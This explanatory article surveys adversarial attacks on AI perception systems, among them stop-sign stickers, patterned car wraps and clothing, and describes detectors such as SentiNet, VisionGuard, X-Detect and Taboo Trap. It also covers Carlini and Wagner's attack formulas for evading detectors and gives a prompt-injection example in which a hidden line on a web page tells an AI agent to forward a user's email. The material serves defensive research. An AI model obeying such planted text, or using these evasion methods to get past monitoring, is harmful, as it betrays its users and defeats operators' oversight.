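# How AI systems can detect manipulated real-world inputs and alert the people who run them

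## What does it mean to deceive an AI system through its inputs?

AI systems act on inputs from outside, such as camera frames, radar echoes, sound, documents, news posts and web pages, and people can tamper with all of these. A *manipulated input* is something in the world, or content published for others to read, that a person has altered so that an AI system draws a wrong conclusion or takes a wrong action. The person doesn't need access to the system's computers. A few stickers on a road sign can be enough, or a false announcement on a site that a trading program reads. To "deceive" a system here means to make it produce an output that suits the attacker and not its owner, whether or not the system has beliefs.

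### Objects, content and instructions

Manipulated inputs come in three kinds. The first, *altered objects and signals*, changes what the sensors pick up. Someone sticks a pattern on a sign, wears one on a shirt, or aims laser pulses at a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) so that it registers an obstacle on an empty road. An *adversarial patch* is a printed or displayed pattern computed to make a vision model err. An attacker can also target the sensor itself. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) presents a dotted sticker for the camera, so the attacker doesn't have to alter every object the camera might film.

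*False content* is untrue when it is written, and sensors and software pass it on unaltered. For example, a system may correctly process every word of a forged invoice or a fake post about a bankruptcy.

*Planted instructions* are text addressed to the AI. A web page might contain a line, invisible to human visitors, instructing any AI agent to forward its user's email. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. It can work because a language model receives its user's request and the page's text through the same channel.

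These kinds of deception can overlap, as when someone holds up a placard with a written command in front of a robot, but detecting each kind requires different evidence. A computed pattern may leave statistical traces in the pixels, while a competent forgery may leave none and be detectable only by checking it against information from other sources. A planted instruction can be short, plain and free of false statements. The evidence against it is that it comes from a source, such as a web page, that has no authority to instruct the system.

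Accidents can produce the same wrong outputs as attacks. Mud can cover a lens, fog can scatter light, a radar unit can fail, or a correctly working model can handle a scene badly. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2022 RAND report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, examines one such case, the fatal collision of an Uber test car with a pedestrian in 2018. In the last 5.6 seconds before the collision, the software changed its label for the woman at least six times, each time discarding the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. An attack might also produce unstable labels, so an alarm that reacts to them would be useful in either case, but it could not establish whether anyone had meant harm.

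Attacks also differ in where the tampering happens. A *physical attack* changes objects or signals in front of the sensors. A *digital attack* edits the data after the sensor has recorded them, inside the computer or on the way to it. Much early research was digital: researchers changed the pixels of an image file by amounts too small to notice. Anyone who can do that to a working system has already broken into it and can attack it in other ways. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), ordinary cyber attacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones for someone with that access. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, therefore puts strong cyber defence first. But cyber defence does little to stop a sticker, a fake post or a planted instruction,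 because the attacker stays outside the system.

### Why a learned model can be confidently wrong

An image classifier gives a picture a score for each label it can assign. Training adjusts many internal values, called weights, until the right label usually scores highest on the example pictures. The classifier can come to rely on any pattern in the pixels that helps, whether or not a person would notice it.

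Suppose a simplified classifier calculates the lead in score of "speed limit" over "stop" as a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, where every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05. Random speckle of 0.01 per pixel mostly cancels out and typically moves the sum by about 0.05. An attacker who knows the weights can shift each pixel by the same 0.01 in the direction that raises the sum, which moves it by 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5, a hundred times as far. Shifting only 500 pixels this way by 0.2 each has the same effect, and is roughly what a sticker does. The standard formula for turning scores into a confidence converts a lead of 5 over a single rival into 99.3 percent.

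Real networks stack many such sums with non-linear steps in between, so attackers use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each pixel. The same principle applies, and it explains why a model that handles rain and dirt well can still fail on a pattern that covers a small part of the picture. It also explains why the model can be confident when it is wrong, since the confidence score only compares labels with one another and doesn't measure whether the picture resembles anything in the training data.

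Weaknesses of this sort also occur outside vision. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) found 31 classes of weakness in generative AI and traced many of them to the training data and the learning process. Most of the classes differ fundamentally from traditional software flaws.

### The stop-sign stickers

In the best-known demonstration, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers that looked like graffiti on a real stop sign, and a classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017).

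The difficulty was to find one pattern that survives changes of distance, angle and light as well as the inaccuracy of a printer. Their algorithm, Robust Physical Perturbations, searches for the pattern δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over x of J( f(x + T(M·δ)), y\* )

M is a mask that confines the pattern to chosen areas of the sign. The first term, weighted by λ, keeps the change small, and NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. J measures how far the output of the classifier f is from the attacker's target label, y\*. The average is taken over many views x of the sign, including photographs from various positions and synthetic variations, and T adjusts the pattern to fit each view. To place the mask, the researchers first computed a pattern over the whole sign, with a penalty that favours few changed pixels, then put the stickers where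 the changes were concentrated.

In the laboratory, the stickers made the first classifier give the wrong label from all 15 camera positions, between 5 and 40 feet away. In video from a moving car, it mislabeled 84.8 percent of the sampled frames. A second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, gave the wrong label in 80 percent of the laboratory tests and 87.5 percent of the sampled frames. Confidence varied a good deal. At 40 feet, the first classifier assigned a confidence of 0.68 to the false label and 0.14 to "stop", while the second assigned 0.99 to its false label.

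The conditions favoured the attack, because Eykholt and colleagues had built both classifiers, knew everything about them, and cropped the sign out of every image by hand. When the cropping was partly random, the share of images given the chosen false label fell to 70 and 60 percent. A car must also find the sign in the scene first, using an object detector, a vision model that both locates and names things. In October 2017, a reply reported that standard detectors were not fooled by the altered stop signs (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, 2017). But by the end of December, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017), in *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, reported new stickers that hid a stop sign from YOLO, a popular object detector, in almost every frame until the camera was three or four feet away.

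### The patterned car of August 2026

At the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, the researcher Bill Swearingen and the media company Donut Media drove a 2009 Toyota Yaris, fully covered in a patterned wrap, past a camera from Flock, whose devices read number plates and log passing vehicles. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), Swearingen's software tests a pattern on object-detection software, alters it if the object underneath is still recognised, and tests it again. Swearingen reports about 31 million tests and says the resulting patterns defeat all 11 open-source algorithms he tried. The car remains plainly visible in the footage, but the pattern targets the software that detects cars.

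Swearingen said the test had proved the pattern effective, though Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* cautioned that it was one test, with no video yet. Carscoops' September follow-up, *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), reported that the software's confidence that a vehicle was present was above 90 percent with the car unwrapped. With the body wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only when the team covered the windows as well. Carscoops reports no comparison with a plain wrap over body and windows, so it is unclear how much of the result was due to the pattern.

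The camera's confidence threshold matters more for detection than the wrap does. According to Swearingen, the camera takes and saves a photo only if the confidence reaches 75 percent. If that is right, a car that scores 74 percent leaves no photo, and the people who run the camera cannot tell a successful attack from an empty road.

### What works in the field

Zhang and colleagues studied the same gap between demonstrations and real-world use for the US Department of Defense. They fixed printed patches to a Jeep, drove it through high desert, and filmed it with a drone from heights of up to 400 feet. They gave the attacker every advantage, including complete knowledge of the three object detectors. When they inserted the patches digitally into image files, detection rates fell to nearly zero. At around 100 feet, the printed patches made the software mistake the Jeep for two separate objects.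 Higher up, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared. The researchers estimated that an attacker might need patches the size of football fields to defeat surveillance from realistic distances.

Cruder methods often reduced accuracy more than computed disturbances did. In a test of software that identifies speakers by voice, a computed disturbance that listeners cannot hear lowered accuracy from 82 to 70 percent, while plain static lowered it to 56 percent and a reduced sampling rate to 32 percent. In radar images, simulated metal reflectors on vehicles cut a recognition score from 57 to 32, but retraining on such images brought it back to 56.

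The report concludes that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to military systems than academic research implies, because they demand too much knowledge and are too hard to deliver. That seems sound for mobile vehicles under aerial surveillance, but some of the supporting arithmetic favors the defender. The report estimates that a patch which works 99 percent of the time would still let a camera at 30 frames per second identify the vehicle every 3.3 seconds. This assumes, as the report acknowledges in a note, that errors in different frames are unrelated, but consecutive frames of one scene are nearly identical. The report also leaves out decoys, false content and planted instructions. Distance and bad printing do not weaken the last two, because a web page reaches every reader intact.

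Attacks using altered road signs have had mixed results on commercial cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported altered signs that consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tried three published attacks, including the stop-sign stickers, on four recent car models. Of 30 combinations, 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers. However, the stickers hid the stop sign from one of the cars in all three runs.

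Wang and colleagues suspect that memory explains why many of the attacks failed. Once three of the four cars had recognised a sign, they remembered it until they had passed it, even if it had been out of view for a minute. An attacker trying to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed throughout the approach, whereas a false sign has to fool the car only once. Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it also resisted every attack, and the car that was fooled had it. An attack built on some other model will probably fail against a given car, but it may work every time, and the owner can't tell in advance which will happen.

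### What the attacker knows

How well an attack works depends in part on what the attacker knows. An attack is called *white-box* if the attacker knows the model completely and *black-box* if the attacker has to build a substitute and hope that what fools it also fools the original. Zhang and colleagues measured the steps between, using digital attacks on a small image classifier that was right 73 percent of the time on clean pictures. Its accuracy fell to 8 percent when the attacker had full knowledge, and to 10 percent when the attacker had the training data and the network's design but not its weights. It fell to 15 percent with the design alone, 16 percent with the data alone, and 18 percent with neither. On this simple task, then, secrecy reduced the loss of accuracy by ten percentage points.

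Attackers also differ in how much they know about the detector meant to notice the attack. They may not know it exists, may be able to try inputs and watch for a reaction, or may have a full copy to practise on. An *adaptive attacker* knows the detector and designs the manipulation to pass it. Evtimov and colleagues warned in 2017 that no existing defence held up well enough against this kind of attacker.

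### From the input to the operator

An attacker loses a lot when an attack is discovered, because engineers can then retrain the model on it. But an attack that hides something is hard to discover, because it succeeds when the system doesn't react. To catch such attacks, a *detector* scores how likely it is that someone has manipulated an input, and raises an alarm if the score passes a *threshold*. The alarm should set off a *fallback*, a cautious action that the system takes by itself, such as stopping the vehicle or holding the order. It should also send an *alert* to the *operator*, the person responsible for the running system: a driver, a remote assistant, a border officer, or a security administrator. Even a correct alarm is of little use if it comes after the car has crossed the junction, or if nobody can interpret the alert it sends.

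Two rates describe the detector. The *detection rate* is the share of manipulated inputs on which it raises an alarm, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of ordinary inputs on which it does so. Take an invented test with 100 manipulated and 10,000 ordinary inputs:

| | Manipulated | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 200 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,800 |

Suppose a detector checks 100 manipulated inputs and 10,000 ordinary ones, with a detection rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 2 percent. Of its 290 alarms, 200 are false, and the proportion of false alarms rises when attacks are rarer. If it scores 30 camera frames a second, each on its own, a 2 percent rate means 36 false alarms a minute. If the operator raises the threshold, the detector might catch 70 of the manipulated inputs and flag 20 of the ordinary ones. The false alarm rate would drop to 0.2 percent, but 30 attacks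 would get through instead of 10.

The *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from radar engineering) plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it, the *AUC*, is the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Papers often report the AUC because it does not depend on a choice of threshold. But an operator has to choose one, usually where false alarms are rare, and two detectors with the same AUC can perform very differently there. All these figures hold only for the manipulations in the test. An attacker who finds a way to lower the score of a manipulated input changes the curve itself, and the operator cannot reverse that change by choosing a different threshold.

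## Can a model tell from a single image that it is being tricked?

A detector with only one image has no second view of the scene for comparison, so it must find a side effect of the manipulation, either in the image or in how the model responds to it. Tests are more convincing when researchers printed a pattern and filmed it than when they pasted it into an image file, because blur, glare and distance can erase the traces a detector relies on.

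### A region with too much influence

A patch that works in many different scenes has to influence the classifier more than everything else in the picture does. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and colleagues, 2018) treats that strong influence as a sign of an attack. The method needs no examples of attacks, and it runs all its tests on the classifier it protects.

SentiNet first looks for the region of the image that most influenced the prediction. It uses Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients in a network's last layers to estimate how much each area contributed to a given label and produces a heat map. SentiNet keeps the areas with values above 15 percent of the map's maximum. These may include unaltered parts of the scene, such as the face next to a sticker. To remove them, SentiNet cuts the image into segments, runs the classifier on each, and makes heat maps for the other labels predicted with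 the most confidence. It then subtracts the areas that those maps share with the first one, which should leave mostly the sticker, if there is one.

Next, SentiNet pastes the region onto a set of clean images, 100 in the experiments, and counts how many are then given the suspect image's label. A high count alone doesn't justify an alarm, because a region that covers most of a picture will determine the label of almost any image. SentiNet therefore fills the same region with a harmless pattern, usually random noise, pastes it onto the clean images, and records the classifier's average confidence. If the region is small, the noise leaves most of each picture visible and the confidence stays high.

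Some invented numbers show how the two measurements work together:

| Region that drives the prediction | Clean images taken over | Average confidence with noise instead |
|---|---|---|
| Small sticker | 92 of 100 | 0.85 |
| Dog that fills most of the frame | 88 of 100 | 0.20 |
| Small traffic light | 3 of 100 | 0.90 |

Only the sticker combines a high count with high confidence. SentiNet determines what is normal by taking both measurements for a set of clean images and fitting a curve to the highest confidence found at each count. If the curve is at 0.25 for counts around 90, the sticker lies far above it. SentiNet raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a margin that it also estimates from clean images.

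Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on edited images. They pasted in a well-known patch that makes classifiers answer "toaster", at random positions and covering about a quarter of the picture. SentiNet detected 98.5 percent of the 338 images where the patch succeeded and raised false alarms on 4.75 percent of ordinary images. It did worse on road signs, some of them only 30 pixels across. The attack there was a backdoor, in which someone had trained the network to misread any stop sign with a yellow flower on it. SentiNet detected 85 percent of these signs and raised false alarms on 13 percent of the clean ones.

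Each SentiNet check took 7.6 to 23.3 seconds, depending on how much of the work ran in parallel, while the prediction alone took 2.5 seconds on the same machine. Newer hardware would shorten this, but SentiNet still needs hundreds of extra predictions per image. Chou and colleagues considered the delay acceptable for face recognition but possibly impractical for driving.

The method also assumes that the patch is small. Partly transparent patches that covered more than 35 percent of the image passed as ordinary and still fooled the classifier 90 percent of the time. Chou and colleagues also tried to compute small patches that changed the label without showing up on the heat map, but at most 10 percent did both. *SpaNN* (2025) describes a later detector built to find several patches at once. It uses the activity in the first layer of the protected network instead of a heat map for one label,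 and it applies a range of thresholds rather than a single one.

SentiNet starts from a label and searches for its cause, so it is poorly suited to patterns that hide things. If a person in a patterned shirt disappears from an object detector's output, there is no label to start from. SentiNet may also have trouble with the stop-sign stickers that Eykholt and colleagues computed for views of one sign, because those stickers might not change how a model labels pictures of anything else. Chou and colleagues did not test SentiNet on them.

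### An output that changes too easily

A computed pattern often depends on details unrelated to what the object is, so a small change to the picture may break the attack while leaving an ordinary image correctly labeled. *Real-Time Detectors for Digital and Physical Adversarial Inputs to Perception Systems* (Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) presents VisionGuard, a detector built on this idea. It runs the classifier on the image, compresses or brightens the image, runs the classifier again, and measures how much the output changes.

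The output is a list of probabilities, one for each label. Call the list p before the change and q after it. VisionGuard measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the lists are identical and grows as they move apart:

D(p ‖ q) = sum over labels c of p_c · log( p_c / q_c )

Swapping p and q gives a different value, so VisionGuard computes both and uses the smaller. It raises an alarm if that value reaches a threshold τ:

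J = min( D(p ‖ q), D(q ‖ p) ), alarm if J ≥ τ

Suppose a classifier with two labels gives a stickered stop sign scores of 0.70 for "speed limit" and 0.30 for "stop". Brightening the image changes these scores to 0.20 and 0.80. With natural logarithms, the two divergences are 0.58 and 0.53, so J, the smaller one, is 0.53. For a clean sign whose scores move from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.90 and 0.10, J is 0.02. At the threshold of 0.43 that Kantaros and colleagues used for road signs, the first sign sets off an alarm and the second doesn't.

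Which change works best depends on the attack. Light JPEG compression detected tiny digital edits to the pixels of ordinary photographs with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.998. For the physical tests, Kantaros and colleagues put black and white stickers on real signs and took 4,007 phone pictures of altered signs and 2,645 of clean ones. With one of the two classifiers from the original sticker experiments, compression reached an AUC of only 0.66, while strong brightening reached 0.89. Compression discards fine detail, but the stickers are large enough to survive it, whereas brightening makes the black ones fade. VisionGuard needs no training on attacks, but whoever sets it up still has to guess what kind of attack to expect.

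On the photographed signs, the threshold of 0.43 gave a detection rate of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 19 percent. The same threshold made no errors on 42 altered and 33 clean frames from the earlier drive-by videos of Eykholt and colleagues, but the set of photographed signs is larger and therefore a better guide. A false alarm on about one in five clean signs is far too many for a car. The rate is this high partly because Kantaros and colleagues set the threshold at the point on the ROC curve closest to perfect detection, which gives the two error rates equal weight even though nearly every sign on a real road is clean.

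VisionGuard is much faster than SentiNet. It took 0.018 seconds to check a small picture of a sign and 0.08 seconds to check a larger photograph. When Kantaros and colleagues added mild random noise to clean images, VisionGuard's AUC for telling the noisy images from the clean ones was close to 0.5, which is close to chance, so dust or speckle alone should rarely cause an alarm.

They assumed an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. They argued that an attack that accounts for the detector would be too slow to compute while a car is driving. That may hold for someone who alters the video stream, but a person who prints stickers can spend weeks on the computation beforehand.

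### Several tests and a reason for the alert

An alarm from SentiNet or VisionGuard means only that a number has passed a limit, which gives an operator little to act on. In a shop, acting on it could mean accusing a customer of theft. In *X-Detect*, Hofman, Giloni and colleagues (2023) therefore designed a detector that provides explanations for its alarms, intended for shopping carts with cameras that recognise each product. A thief could put a patch on an expensive bottle of wine so that the cart registers it as a carton of milk.

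X-Detect identifies the product again in two other ways and raises an alert if the answer differs from the cart's. One test cuts the object out of its background and finds distinctive points on it, such as the corners of a logo. It compares these with ten stored photographs of each product and picks the product that matches best. The other test, which resembles VisionGuard, makes several versions of the picture by blurring, sharpening or darkening it, adding noise, or slightly changing its style. It then runs the cart's own model on every version and adds up the probabilities.

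Each test also produces the explanation that the operator sees. The first test produces a picture with lines connecting points on the suspect item to matching points on a stored photograph. If the cart has registered milk and the lines lead to a wine bottle, an employee can check the alert at a glance. The second produces the altered pictures, each with the label it received. Hofman and colleagues present examples of both explanations but report no trial of whether shop staff understood them or made better decisions.

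Hofman and colleagues printed 17 patches, stuck them on real products and recorded 1,700 videos of people placing the products in a cart, and another 1,700 without patches. The table gives the results for a patch computed for the cart's own model and for one computed for a different type of model.

| Version of X-Detect | Own model: detection rate | Own model: false alarm rate | Different model: detection rate | Different model: false alarm rate |
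|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching points only | 98% | 30% | 95% | 31% |
| Altered pictures only | 89% | 7% | 77% | 7% |
| Both, probabilities added | 92% | 0% | 85% | 4% |
| Altered pictures first, then matching points | 88% | 0% | 75% | 2% |

Combining the two tests removed most of the false alarms, because they seldom made the same mistake on a genuine item. The abstract gives a false alarm rate of zero, but the table shows a higher rate for at least one model. The detection rates count only the attacks that fooled the cart. Those were 80 percent of the attacks against its own model and 28 percent of the attacks against other types.

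Hofman and colleagues argue that a thief who repeats the trick will soon be caught. That would be true if each miss were independent of the others, but a patch that gets past X-Detect once on a particular bottle may well do so again. They also tried to compute patches that would fool both the cart and X-Detect. The computation failed until they relaxed some settings, and X-Detect still caught at least 90 percent of the resulting patches.

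A check took about 0.4 seconds, which is quick enough for a cart. The approach suits shops because they can photograph every product on a fixed list and add new products without retraining. There is no such catalogue of everything a car may encounter on the road.

### Learning from examples of attacks

A detector can learn what manipulated pictures look like instead of testing how the model reacts. Hofman and colleagues compared X-Detect with two detectors of this kind on the same videos. Against patches computed for the cart's model, one caught 13 percent of attacks with no false alarms. The other caught 40 percent but raised false alarms on 32 percent of ordinary videos. How well such detectors work depends heavily on whether the attack resembles their training examples.

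Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, report a detection rate of 100 percent and a false alarm rate of zero. They built AD² for end-to-end driving systems, in which one network turns sensor data into a driving plan and need not produce a list of objects that a detector could check. AD² uses pictures from three cameras at two successive moments rather than a single image. A small network reduces the pictures to short lists of numbers. Further layers compare these lists across cameras and over time, then label the input as clean or as one of three attacks.

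Sahu and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA to simulate the three attacks, none of which involves printed objects. Sound waves shake a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture, electromagnetic interference produces coloured strips, and digital changes to the pixels create ghost objects. Blurring every frame cut one system's driving score, which combines distance completed with traffic offences, from 100 to 0.13. Blurring only about two frames a second cut it to 36.

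AD² classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, taking 0.16 milliseconds for each. The test used a different route from the training, but the same simulator and three attacks. Sahu and colleagues also tried two methods that flag departures from clean images without being trained on the attacks. Both detected the blur but missed every ghost-object sample. The perfect score therefore shows that AD² can recognise attacks it was trained on, but the test did not cover new attacks or real cameras.

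The false alarm rate of zero comes from a test with 1,780 clean samples, and a detector with a true rate of up to about 0.17 percent could plausibly make no errors in a test that size. At the simulator's 20 frames a second, a rate of 0.17 percent would mean about two false alarms a minute if errors in different frames were unrelated.

### Detectors that look for patches

Other learned detectors search the image for the patch itself. Early versions looked for unusually strong variation between neighbouring pixels, since computed patches often resemble coloured noise. Attackers responded with *naturalistic patches*, which look like a dog or a cartoon. In *NAPGuard*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to find these. According to the paper's supplement, the training emphasises the features that make a patch effective, and at run time the model suppresses those that merely make it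 look natural. NutNet, from *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (2024), is designed to catch both patches that hide an object and patches that create a false one. It learns what ordinary images look like and searches for parts that don't fit.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences on the same 94,000 edited images, which contained 94 types of patch. Their main measure is average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects how many of the people in the images an object detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. Patches that hide people from the detector reduced the average score to 31. After a defence located and covered the patches, the score rose to about 76 with NAPGuard and 77 with NutNet. NAPGuard took 459 milliseconds per image and NutNet 71, while PAD, a third defence with a similar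 score, took about 30 seconds.

NAPGuard marked the location of patches more accurately than any other method, but the fewest attacks succeeded against NutNet. A defence that covers the right part of a patch can restore the correct output without outlining the whole patch. Finding the patch matters more for a system that should alert someone, and high average precision doesn't guarantee that the system will find it. The scores also can't be converted into a false alarm rate.

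In a smaller physical test, Zheng and colleagues used a phone to film 30 types of printed patch, producing 540 frames. The attacks weakened with distance and in bright light. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of straight ahead, with average precision 30 to 50 percent lower than at other angles. This weakness matters because a patch on someone's chest faces the camera directly as the person walks towards it.

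Performance also drops on unfamiliar pictures. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test of NAPGuard on edited images from five collections. Its average precision at finding patches was 99 on the collection used to train it, but between 43 and 58 on the other four, because it often drew the box too small or missed the patch entirely. PAD sometimes mistook buildings behind pedestrians for patches. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that patches combined with natural noise degrade a model considerably more than tests on clear pictures suggest.

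Zheng and colleagues found that naturalistic patches were hard to catch mainly because they differed from the training examples. Retraining existing defences on the new, more varied collection improved them by about 15 percent on average. An attacker can still design a pattern unlike those in the collection.

### Printed clothes that escape detection

Clothing is hard for patch detectors because a pattern can cover most of the body and bends with the cloth. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one set of clothes, patterned with a single patch repeated across the fabric, defeated several defences in both edited images and physical tests.

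Repetition can leave a trace, since sharp lines appear where one copy meets the next, and a patch detector can pick these up. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, set out to remove them without weakening the attack. They let neighbouring copies overlap and search for the best line along which to cut from one to the other. Each point on a possible line has a cost:

e = (1 + μ·w) · ‖P₁ − P₂‖²

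P₁ and P₂ are the colours of the two copies at that point. The weight w measures how strongly the person detector reacts to changes there, and μ sets how much w counts. The line with the lowest total runs where the colours nearly match and where a change barely weakens the attack.

Huang and colleagues then printed patterned clothes and filmed people wearing them with an ordinary surveillance camera, mounted three metres up indoors and five metres up outdoors. The object detector YOLO-v5 found people in normal clothes every time. It found people in the patterned clothes 9 percent of the time when they stood still. That rose to 36 percent when they walked, because their moving limbs covered parts of the pattern and exposed the outline of the body.

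The NAPGuard test used 525 real-world images for each of eight patterns. The last column below shows how often each pattern made the older detector YOLO-v2 miss the wearer or get their location wrong. This happened 17 percent of the time with plain white clothing.

| Pattern | Images flagged by NAPGuard, of 525 | Failures of YOLO-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 378 | 46% |
| AdvReal | 352 | 54% |
| AdvPatch | 133 | 53% |
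| AdvTexture | 47 | 40% |
| AdvTshirt | 24 | 50% |
| NatPatch | 5 | 69% |
| AdvSerial | 1 | 90% |
| TRDPatch | 0 | 65% |

Huang and colleagues attribute AdvSerial's result to the hidden seams, but the rest of the table suggests that this is only part of the explanation. NAPGuard also missed nearly every image with NatPatch, an older naturalistic pattern of the kind it was built to find. The test images may have differed greatly from its training images, as those in the four unfamiliar collections did. Huang and colleagues give no false alarm rate, so it's unclear whether a lower threshold would have caught more of the patterns without raising too many false alarms.

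The attack doesn't work equally well against every object detector. A pattern computed for YOLO-v2 reduced the share of people found by YOLO-v8 to 64 percent, but the newer YOLO-v12 still found 92 percent. An attacker who doesn't know which object detector a camera uses can't count on staying hidden. Evading the patch detector took less knowledge. Huang and colleagues had detectors like NAPGuard in mind when they removed the seams, but they did not use NAPGuard to compute the pattern.

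## Can a detector be trusted against an attacker who knows how it works?

Researchers disagree about whether it is easier to notice an attack than to resist one. Anderson and Shumailov, in *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning*, argue that noticing is much easier, so a model that fails under attack can still serve as an early warning. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tried ten detectors and defeated all of them. An attacker who has a copy of a detector can search for an input that fools the model and also keeps the detector's score low.

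### The case for a fragile component

Anderson and Shumailov begin with attacks that exhaust a model instead of fooling it. An attacker can search for inputs that take as much time or energy as possible to process, and the worst slow some language software by a factor of hundreds or thousands. It is hard to build a model that has no such inputs, but operators can easily limit the time spent on each input and raise an alarm when one reaches the limit. These inputs also tend to look odd, like a Russian text with a few Chinese characters.

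The same reasoning applies to manipulated images. Training a model on many attacks makes it more robust, but limits its performance and leaves it open to other attacks. Its failure on strange inputs is a fault if the model works alone, but becomes useful if the model belongs to a larger system that can respond in another way, such as a car that can sound an alarm and stop safely. Anderson and Shumailov compare such a model to the canary in a mine.

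Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues (2018), in *The Taboo Trap*, describe an alarm of this sort. It uses the network's *activations*, the values that the units inside the network take as it processes an input. The designer runs the training images through the network, notes the largest activation in each layer for each image, and uses these values to choose a limit for the layer. In one version the limit is the 1st percentile, so at this stage nearly all the images exceed it. The designer then retrains the network with an added penalty:

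total loss = classification loss + λ × (number of activations at or above their layer's limit)

The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. After training, the network still classifies ordinary images well while keeping its activations below the limits. Suppose the largest activations in one layer originally ranged from 5 to 12, and the designer set the limit at 5. In the retrained network, an ordinary picture might peak at 4.6. A manipulated picture that drives the layer to 6.3 sets off the alarm, although 6.3 would have been normal before retraining. The check adds almost no computation, because the network computes these values anyway.

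The designer can also restrict other layers, units or ranges, and keep the choice secret. Shumailov and colleagues treat this choice like a cryptographic key. They cite the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A manufacturer could give two products different keys, so that an attack developed on one would not work on the other.

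On handwritten digits, the Taboo Trap detected 99 percent of images altered in a single large step, with false alarms on fewer than 1 percent of ordinary images. It detected only 14 percent of the images made by DeepFool, an attack that refines its changes over several steps. An older detector, MagNet, caught all the images from both attacks but needed 20 percent more computation. The Taboo Trap's detection rate also depended on its key, ranging from 61 to 94 percent for another attack across three keys, none of which caught more than 12 percent of the DeepFool images. Shumailov and colleagues concede that attacks like DeepFool can break the defence. They designed it for devices with little computing power, to stop attacks that take little computation.

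The key may also be hard to keep secret. In *On the Difficulty of Hiding Keys in Neural Networks*, Kupek, Pasquini and Böhme had full access to a key-based network and extracted bits of its secret key with relatively limited effort. The network was probably the Taboo Trap, since that is the only key-based defence on the reading list in *Exploring the difficulty of hiding keys in neural networks*, the University of Innsbruck's description of the related thesis project. If a manufacturer ships the network inside a product, any buyer who can read it out of the device has the same access.

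### Ten detectors defeated

Carlini and Wagner took their ten detectors from seven recent papers and tested them against attackers with different levels of knowledge. One attacker was unaware of the detector, and another had a full copy of it. Where only the attacker with the copy succeeded, they also tried one who knew the design but had to train a substitute on other data. The test images were handwritten digits and small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes.

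Their basic attack looks for an image x′ that is close to the original x and gets the label that the attacker wants:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term measures the size of the change. The second, ℓ, falls as the target label pulls ahead of its rivals, and c balances the two. To get past a detector as well, Carlini and Wagner treated "manipulated" as one more label with this score:

(D + 1) × (highest score among the ordinary labels)

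D is the detector's output, which is positive when the detector raises an alarm. The alarm label's score is the highest ordinary score multiplied by 1 + D. Suppose the highest ordinary score is 10. If D is 0.3, the alarm label scores 13, which is the highest score overall. If the attacker lowers D to −0.2, the alarm label scores only 8, so an ordinary label has the highest score. An image whose target label scores higher than every other label, including the alarm label, fools both the classifier and the detector, so the attacker needs only one search.

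In the results table, "larger" means that the attacker has to change the image more than in an attack on the unprotected network.

| What the detector checks | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| An extra "manipulated" label in the classifier | 98.5% caught (digits) | All attacks succeed, 10% larger |
| The image, using a separate network | 98% caught (digits) | All attacks succeed, about 10% larger |
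| The classifier's inner layers, using a separate network | 81% caught, 28% false alarms (photos) | Evaded, 34% larger |
| Rare patterns of variation in the pixels | Works on digits but not photos | Evaded by leaving those patterns unchanged |
| Only the main patterns in the image, discarding the rest | Not tested | Easier to fool than an ordinary network (digits) |
| Statistics of the inner layers | 62% caught, 37% false alarms (digits) | No copy needed |
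| Statistics of a whole set of images | Misses a set of 100 manipulated images | No copy needed |
| Similarity to training images in the last hidden layer | Works on digits but not photos | Evaded, 86% larger (digits) |
| Agreement between runs with random units switched off | 75% caught (digits), 95% (photos) | 98% of attacks succeed, 80% larger (digits), five times larger (photos) |
| The label after a slight blur | 80% of attacks undone (digits) | Evaded, no larger |

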